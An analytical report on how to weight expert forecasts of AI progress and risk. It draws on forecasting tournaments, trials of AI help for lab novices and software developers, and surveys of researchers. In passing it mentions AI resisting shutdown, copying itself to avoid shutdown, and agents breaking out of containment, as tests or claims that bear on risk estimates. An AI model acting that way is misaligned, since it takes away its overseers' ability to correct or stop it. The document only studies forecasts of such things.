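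AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported on 6 December that the Clay Institute regards the proof as historic but will not pay the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it. LEAP's terms mention a report of a solution but not payment, so a yes resolution by the end of 2027 looks likely but not certain.

Many of the low forecasters argued that 2027, and even 2030, was almost impossible because the Clay Institute must wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They may have misread LEAP's terms, but even if they did, the panel's 10% for 2027 was partly a forecast of how the institute would act, so it understates how likely members thought a proof was. The wait does less to explain the 20% by 2030, because a proof published by the end of 2028 would leave time for it.

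If the question resolves yes by the end of 2027, a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.81. That alone wouldn't prove the forecast unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But the miss would be harder to attribute to chance because forecasts on the Olympiad, the language tests, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon were also too low, or look likely to be.

### Recency, interest and optimism

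When nearly every surprise is toward faster progress, anyone who expects fast progress will score well, whether or not they know much about AI. In the 2022 tournament, a person who gave 50% to all four AI outcomes out of enthusiasm would have beaten the experts easily, but would have come last if progress had stalled in 2023. Because a long run of fast progress is in some ways a single event, even dozens of questions about it can't show whether a forecaster was well informed or just optimistic.

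The same difficulty affects any comparison between junior and senior forecasters. The AI Digest respondents were mostly new to the field, but they also followed AI closely enough to take an optional survey about it and expected human-level machines soon. If they proved more accurate than people with Ruth's history, the reason could be recent training, strong interest or a bullish outlook.

In the AI Digest results for 2025, the more bullish forecasters in a generally bullish group did no better than the rest. People who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant.

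Some of the highest-ranked forecasters lost points by expecting too much. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth overall but did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen did the same on RE-Bench. The crowd also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

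Weighting forecasters by their records on other subjects isn't a reliable solution either. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some of LEAP's public participants, and those with better records tended to give lower odds on the Millennium Prize question. The relationship was weak, with no correlation above 0.27 on any question, but weighting the public's answers by those records would have moved the forecast slightly in the wrong direction.

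To measure the effect of recency, an organiser would need questions on which optimists can lose, as the tournament's experts did on climate technology. The office could mix AI measures that have been rising quickly with others that have stalled, without telling the panel which are which. It could then compare people who expect HLMI at about the same date but last built a model at different times. If the people who still build models were more accurate on both kinds of question, optimism could not explain their advantage, but closer attention to AI news might. The office would therefore need to ask how many hours a week each person spends following the field.

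## Forecasts compared with experiments and tests

Optimistic forecasts face a harder test in experiments where people use AI for real work than they have on benchmark questions, because the AI may help less than expected. In two 2025 experiments, one with novices in a biology laboratory and one with experienced software developers, AI helped less than experts had forecast. In a slightly earlier survey, biologists' forecasts of an AI test score had been too low.

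### A virology test passed years early

From December 2024 to February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the specialists had a doctorate, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

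The survey mainly covered how AI might change the risk of an epidemic, but respondents also predicted when AI would reach certain levels of ability. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and the research group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it.

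OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so some respondents probably gave a date after 2030 for something an existing model could do, although the version released in April may have been better than the one announced.

Old information alone can't explain a miss of five years or more, because for that to be the cause, these respondents would have had to picture AI as it was in about 2020. They more likely expected slow progress, or thought that troubleshooting experiments needed a kind of knowledge that language models couldn't learn from text.

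The respondents may also have overestimated the virologists. The institute measured the human teams only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess the score that AI needed to reach. Even a respondent who knew everything about AI would have given too late a date if they expected too much of the teams.

This was one question about one test, and the whole panel could easily make the same mistake. Including superforecasters did not reduce that risk, since they also expected such abilities to take until about 2030.

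### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks, with safety training but no human guidance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

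Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. Their median forecasts were:

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
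| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The actual percentages represent five people without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out that AI helped. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 14% for the internet-only group and 2% to 13% for the AI group. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% for novices without AI is therefore consistent with the result, but the virologists' 30% is not. For novices with AI, every group's median forecast was too high.

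The differences between groups of forecasters have weak statistical support. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the AI condition and 0.179 for the internet-only condition. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727, respectively. All four are above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Parry and colleagues call the ordering of the groups robust, which seems too strong. When they resampled their data many times, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in just over three-quarters of the samples.

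The list of the most accurate individuals is better evidence. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on twelve questions about the trial, and the best 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If virologists were as accurate as everyone else, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of none making the list. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 15 was arbitrary. Even so, the virologists probably did do worse, but it is unclear by how much.

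### Do experts misjudge beginners?

One explanation is that virologists have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The internet-only forecast is a good test of this because it doesn't involve AI. The virologists' median forecast was 23 percentage points too high for novices with only the internet and 35 points too high for novices with AI, so about two-thirds of their error was present without AI.

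The virologists' view of how much AI would help was more reasonable. They forecast a rise from 30% to 40%, a factor of 1.33, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI doubles the success rate. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated a factor of 1.32 for completing the three core ones. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35, so a doubling is also possible. But if both groups had started from the true 6.6%, the virologists' factor would have given a closer forecast for novices with AI, 8.8% compared with the superforecasters' 13%.

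That comparison assumes that AI's help acts as a multiplier. If AI instead adds a fixed number of percentage points, the virologists' forecast of a ten-point increase was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters' forecast of eight. Either way, the two groups disagreed far more about novices than about how much AI would help.

The virologists may still have understood beginners well enough but overestimated their chance of completing all three tasks. Novices could do some of the work, since 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, one of the core tasks. But a novice with a two-in-three chance at each of three tasks has only about a 30% chance of completing them all, if the tasks are independent. A virologist who was somewhat too hopeful about each task could therefore have given a forecast for all three that was far too high. Superforecasters have more practice at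 multiplying probabilities.

Virologists may also have been thinking of their own students, who have chosen the field and have someone to ask. The trial's novices had to work out for themselves which materials to order from a list that included irrelevant ones. Some novices gave up, but this explains little of the forecasting error, because the success rate was at most 8% even among the 64 people in the internet-only group who attended regularly.

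The data support the idea that experts overrate unsupervised beginners but don't show why. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial calls beginners' ability "previously a major point of disagreement" and counts settling that disagreement as one of the trial's main benefits.

### Three kinds of knowledge

A good forecast of the laboratory trial required knowing how the procedures work, what current AI models can do, and how well beginners perform without help. The virologists knew the procedures. Recent lab work would have kept that knowledge up to date, but they wouldn't have learned from it how often unsupervised undergraduates succeed.

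Respondents in the first biology study underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory trial. By the time of the second survey, anyone following the subject could have read that o3 matched a team of virologists, which was a good reason to expect AI to help novices a great deal. According to the METR essay, the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. Up-to-date knowledge of test scores may therefore have made some forecasts of the trial worse.

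The experts may also have made both errors partly because they overrated people. An expert who overrates virology teams will expect AI to take longer to match them, and one who overrates novices will expect too many of them to succeed. This is a guess, because nobody asked the first panel what score it expected from the human teams.

Superforecasters accurately predicted how unaided novices would perform but made the same error as other forecasters about the virology test. A strong record on geopolitical questions may help with estimating how often people complete a difficult project, but much less with judging what a new model can do.

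An office that needs a forecast of this kind could ask one group how often people succeed without AI and another by what factor AI changes that rate, then multiply the answers. It would be better still to measure the rate without AI. A small pilot with unaided novices would have shown that 30% was far too high, whereas reweighting the groups could not have brought the forecast for novices with AI below 16%.

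Parry and colleagues found that a measured baseline can change forecasts substantially. Three months after the first survey, they showed the forecasters the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and 65 of the 77 answered again. The median forecast for novices with AI fell from 27% in the original survey to 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk fell only slightly.

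The new baseline will go out of date too. According to the METR essay, companies launched four leading models during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. An expert who cites 5.2% in December 2026 is describing models from the summer of 2025, used by people who were still learning how to get good answers from them.

### Developers who felt faster

Ruth's question is about software, so METR's trial of software developers is much more relevant to it than evidence from novices in a laboratory. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then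 determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to forecast the result. The machine-learning group included people from leading AI companies. All received a detailed description of the developers, the projects and the experiment, and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

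The table converts the results to a task that takes one hour without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

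The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been small, but none of the forecasts is close to that range.

The machine-learning experts did no better than the economists at predicting how AI models would affect a developer's work on a large, old project, even though some of them presumably built or tested such models for a living. The developers, who knew those projects well, overestimated the benefit by 43 percentage points, compared with 57 for the machine-learning experts. Hands-on experience of the work, rather than of building AI, was therefore associated with an error about a quarter smaller.

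That comparison is rough because there were only 16 developers, and they forecast individual tasks while the experts forecast an overall ratio. But it is another reason to check that an expert's hands-on work matches the question. Ruth's years of training models may be little help in estimating how much AI speeds up an engineer at a bank.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Besides the developers' optimism, which may have led them to use AI when it didn't help, these were:

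- the developers' familiarity with their own projects;
- the size and complexity of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code;
- the unreliability of the AI, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions;
- unwritten knowledge about the code, which the AI lacked.

Most of these are facts about a workplace, and an outside expert could know every benchmark score without knowing any of them. These facts also limit how far the result applies, and Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed people up on new projects or unfamiliar code.

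### Why using the tools did not correct the estimate

Surprisingly, after using AI on about half their tasks, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time it saved only from 24% to 20%. Yet their forecasts of how long tasks would take were reasonably good, with correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

The developers had no comparison, since someone who finishes a task with AI in 70 minutes never sees the same task done without it in 60. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

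In the laboratory trial, by contrast, Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI thought it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Most of the novices kept failing, and failure in a laboratory is hard to miss. The developers usually finished their tasks, so they had no obvious sign that they were wrong. Hands-on use seems to correct people's beliefs when their results make the error obvious.

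Daily use is therefore good evidence that someone knows what current tools can do, but much weaker evidence that they know how much the tools help. Someone who uses the latest models every day will know that these models can now write a working program, which Ruth may not know. But if the office asks how many months of engineering time AI will save next year, the daily user is guessing at a quantity they have never measured.

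This also limits the value of recent experience in forecasting AI timelines. Some forecasts depend on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and researchers who use AI at work are best placed to report on that. The developer trial is a reason to check their reports against measurements before using them in a forecast.

### A result that aged within months

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

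METR (2026) gives these estimates of the change in time when developers could use AI:

| Developers | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates is statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

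If the returning developers had become 18% faster, anyone still quoting the 19% slowdown at the end of 2025 would have had the direction wrong. The machine-learning experts' forecast that tasks would take 38% less time looked far too optimistic for the spring, but it is at the edge of the interval for the autumn. Perhaps they had a fair idea of where the tools were going but were too early. An optimistic forecast can become accurate just because the tools improve, so a forecaster's score may depend heavily on the month in which someone runs the experiment.

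Later evidence points to larger effects. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on the same programming problem, each with a randomly chosen model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had a reason to hold back tasks. METR was measuring Opus 4.6 as a new model as recently as February 2026, so the result suggests how quickly experience with a particular model can go out of date, although it comes from one task in one pilot.

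*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI's help, though estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR used performance data as well as staff surveys and interviews, so its estimate didn't depend only on how fast the staff felt they were working.

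### What people report now

Self-reported gains from AI have grown much faster than measured gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median answer for how much more valuable AI made their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as making an attractive chart that the project doesn't need.

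The respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the trial involved different people and measured speed instead of value. But METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and it was confident that the two whose finished work it could see had overstated their gains.

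People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Giving extra weight to the heaviest users would therefore raise an office's estimate, but we can't tell from the survey whether that would make it more accurate. Heavy users may gain more, or they may be the people who like AI most. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, which probably makes this problem worse.

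METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. If METR is right, knowing the results of one experiment improved their judgment more than using the tools improved the judgment of the original 16 developers.

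METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about these gains before asking the people doing the work. Nobody has tested whether managers give more accurate answers, and a manager who relies on what engineers say will repeat their mistakes. But METR's suggestion means that Ruth's move to grants has not disqualified her on every question. If she sees what forty research teams deliver each year, and when, she may be a better judge than someone inside one of the teams of whether AI has made them faster.

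## AI risk and timeline judgments that cannot yet be scored

Suppose the office also asks Ruth how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. No record of outcomes can show how much her three years away should count against her answer. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes new forecasting tournaments, attributes stalled debates about the distant future to the lack of a reliable way to weigh competing claims. The obvious substitute for such a record is to trust people whose short-range forecasts were accurate.

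### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected both kinds of forecast from the same people. Grace and colleagues give its median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
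| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

After 38 short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Weighting these participants by short-range accuracy would therefore leave the risk estimates roughly unchanged.

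Short-range accuracy may still be relevant. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation below about 0.15 would not reach significance, and most of the questions had little to do with AI. The experts did less badly than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, and the AI experts also gave higher risk estimates, but a general expectation of fast progress could explain both. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

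The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its risk estimates, including the 0.38%, are therefore four years old.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views during four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with people looking for confirming evidence more freely when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback. Their evidence concerns the worried side, but people who put the long-range risk at 0.1% are also unlikely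 to get such feedback.

### Long careers and long reflection

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. The table gives the share of respondents who put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
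| 5 or more years in their field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in their field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in their field | 48.0% |
| Started a doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |

Concern, measured as the share of respondents who gave at least 5%, falls steadily with time in the field, by about ten points in all. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, and they are probably right. They don't report the size of each group, but if 100 respondents had spent 20 years in their field, that group's 48% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. People who started a doctorate by 2003 also had 20-year careers, yet 54.7% of them gave at least 5%. The median answer in the whole survey was exactly 5%, so the threshold also exaggerates small differences, since a respondent who answers 4% instead of 5% is no longer counted as concerned.

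As with the survey's timing answers, these veterans were all still publishing, so the comparison can't show what happens when experts stop.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier between the last two surveys. The mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers may believe that the danger doesn't depend much on the date. Or they may write "5%" to mean unlikely but not negligible, in which case a new answer is little more informative than an old one.

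When asked directly about extinction, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI risk gave a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. On the broader question about good and bad outcomes, both groups' medians were 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about AI risk because they are already worried, so the 9% isn't necessarily the better-informed estimate.

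Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how familiar 111 respondents, most of them academics, were with safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

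The gap was larger on whether "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Field's percentages imply that this was about 3 people out of 20 and 27 out of 66, and that only seven safety researchers answered the question, none of whom agreed. If all seven were among the 20, removing them leaves 3 out of 13 agreeing, or 23%, and in groups this small the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

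Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. Yet respondents who spent five minutes reading about the risk barely changed their views. That is a weak test, but the result gives an office little reason to expect a briefing on safety theory to bring the two sides together.

Being unfamiliar with the concepts on Field's list is different from having out-of-date knowledge. One of the concepts, coherent extrapolated volition, dates from 2004, so a researcher who retired in 2010 might know it better than one who still trains models. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about practical machine learning than the others did.

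### Should current practitioners get more weight?

People at the leading AI companies see results before anyone else. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most right about recent progress, though too optimistic. Sarma and colleagues say the companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, and that outsiders inferring this from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

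Insiders' advantage can be large but short-lived. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. During the summer, an outsider would have been badly wrong about something that staff could see every day, but Anthropic published the figure in September, and anyone could then read it. Companies can also give outsiders access, as Anthropic gave METR for three months. METR may now know more about the state of Anthropic's research than a practitioner at a rival company does.

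Practitioners also know what goes wrong. When Patel argued that AI would soon automate AI research, a reader named Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" that involved using AI all day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing of the sort. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but that AI research is unusually easy to check. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of building AI is defining measures of progress that a system can't game. Patel responded with examples of measures that already work, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Jim's objection is good evidence about Jim's own job, but Wu's is more useful to an office because it identifies a bottleneck that other practitioners can confirm or deny.

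Financial interest is the most familiar reason to distrust a forecast. 80,000 Hours points out that company leaders have an incentive to hype their work, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But this incentive affects timelines and risk estimates differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned odds of catastrophe of about 10–25% while continuing to build AI. Predicting AGI soon attracts investors, but warning of a one-in-four chance of disaster ought to attract regulators, unless it also advertises how powerful the product is. The office therefore has more reason to discount these leaders' timelines than their risk estimates.

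Employees of these companies would still be a self-selected group even if none of them owned shares. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join, and people who think building it is reckless are more likely to stay away. The best reply to this objection is that every group of forecasters is self-selected. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually keen on AI, and most of Field's safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship. 80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group.

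Practitioners who work together also tend to make similar errors. If the errors of ten colleagues have a correlation of 0.8, their average forecast is about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. The information they share may still be true and unavailable elsewhere, so there is reason to ask one of them, but asking the other nine adds little.

Finally, practitioners' view may be narrow. Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's future. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. The best defence of practitioners is that nobody has all the relevant knowledge, and that an office can limit its questions to the parts they know.

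### Should retired and senior researchers get less?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and could then speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate of the probability of catastrophe as about 50%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, puts it at 0%. These figures are informal remarks from a list on the website of PauseAI, a campaign group. The two men may define catastrophe differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. Giving senior researchers more or less weight would not settle the disagreement, since it would affect both men equally.

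A well-known researcher who leaves a company becomes independent of the employer but may still find it hard to abandon a view that made headlines. The researcher also loses access to unreleased results. Hinton's case shows, though, that someone who leaves a company does not necessarily hold on to a comfortable old opinion.

Another argument for trusting senior researchers is that they remember earlier waves of enthusiasm. One of Field's respondents dismissed a forecast of rapid progress as a repeat of Ray Kurzweil's argument that computers would match human intelligence once they had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Someone who has watched several such predictions fail has a reason to doubt the next one.

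In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026), a computer science professor, recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs of an AI takeover: AI agents breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. Aaronson thinks these have now happened, and has little patience with people who respond to each one by naming a new test. Making this complaint requires remembering the old tests, which a newcomer wouldn't know.

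Sceptics can fairly reply that a test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't do a video editor's job. Twenty years ago, hardly anyone would have expected AI to gain those abilities in that order. Changing the test is reasonable when the expert can say what was wrong with the old one, but an expert who changes it every year without explanation is probably defending an old opinion.

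### Which parts of a risk judgment age fastest

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why informed people disagree so much. The institute brought together eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

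They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. For an office, a simpler version with three parts may be enough:

risk = chance that powerful AI arrives in time × chance that people lose control of it × chance that institutions fail to prevent a catastrophe

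Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the overall risk. Suppose Ruth, using what she knew in 2023, gives the three steps probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50% for the period to 2040. Her estimate of the overall risk is then 3%. If she raises the first probability to 80% based on current information, her estimate becomes 8%. If she then decides that governments will have less time to prepare and raises the last probability to 70%, it becomes about 11%.

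Judgments about the speed of AI progress go out of date fastest. In Field's survey, published in February 2025, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. Those figures have probably changed since. But how much an outdated view of speed matters depends on the forecast's deadline. Both groups in the 2023 project gave about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase the total risk by only a ninth, unless an earlier arrival also made AI harder to control or govern. The same outdated view could make a risk estimate for 2035 badly wrong.

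This probably explains why the two groups disagreed little about progress in many AI capabilities, which people discuss constantly. They disagreed more about what happens afterwards. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

Views on how hard AI is to control go out of date faster when they rest on evidence about how models behave than when they rest on theory. The theoretical argument that an AI would resist being switched off has changed little since Ruth left her company, but the behavioural evidence is replaced with every generation of models. The sceptics generally found theory unpersuasive and said that demonstrations would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and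 avoid shutdown. If a sceptic's estimate relies on the absence of such a finding, one test report could make it obsolete, so the office should check when that person last looked at the evidence.

Expectations about institutions change suddenly. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. People who build models have no special insight into institutions. Ruth may have more, since she now works with funders and research institutions. Her knowledge of how slowly they move will stay current longer than her knowledge of any bill they are considering.

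The office could therefore ask different people about each part, applying a strict recency rule to speed and evidence of model behaviour, and a looser one to theory and how institutions work. The weakness of this method is that errors multiply, so if each of the three numbers is 50% too high, the product is more than three times what it should be. *The Economics of p(doom)* also builds its risk estimates from component probabilities, which it describes as rough guesses.

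### Holding experts to their own conditions

An office can detect some outdated risk estimates without waiting for an outcome if it asks experts in advance what would change their minds. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate will rise to 3.37% if the event happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

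If the event happens and the sceptic still says 1%, the estimate is out of date by the sceptic's own reasoning. The sceptic may have a good explanation, but the office now knows to ask for it. If Ruth's 2024 workshop had recorded conditions like these, the office could have checked them against the news since then. Such records would also let Aaronson's complaint about moving tests rest on more than memory.

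The same method suggests that newer information would remove little of the disagreement. Participants expected the best question that both groups found to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, when it resolved in 2030. If seven years of news on that question would change so little, three missed years are unlikely to be the main reason why Ruth's estimate for 2100 differs from a colleague's. However, the participants could be wrong about how they would react, and several surprises together could move their estimates further than one would.

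When opinions are this far apart, the averaging method can matter more than the weights. The table combines the two groups' final medians, 20% and 0.12%. The second row uses the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities more influence.

| Method | Equal weights | Concerned group weighted three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 10% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | 6.2% |

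At equal weights, switching methods changes the answer sixfold, while tripling one group's weight changes it by a factor of 1.5 or 3.6, depending on the method. No outcome can show which method is right here, so the office would do better to report both groups' estimates than to publish one number. It may not need one number to choose a policy. One of the sceptics argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance.

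### Two forecasters in November 2026

Patel interviews AI researchers for a living and is not known for building models. In a June 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", Patel called AI's inability to keep learning a huge bottleneck. In an interview with the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

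Part of the reason was new information. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem. But Patel also came to see AI research as similar to the kind of mathematics that AI is good at, because both reward persistence and allow results to be checked. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions, and answers that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability.

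Most of this change took three months. A forecast from Patel in August would have misled anyone who used it in November, even though Patel had been talking to leading researchers all along. The new forecast is also not fully independent, because Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped with the research and writing. When Patel and Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo both expect superintelligence soon, the office should count that as less than two separate opinions.

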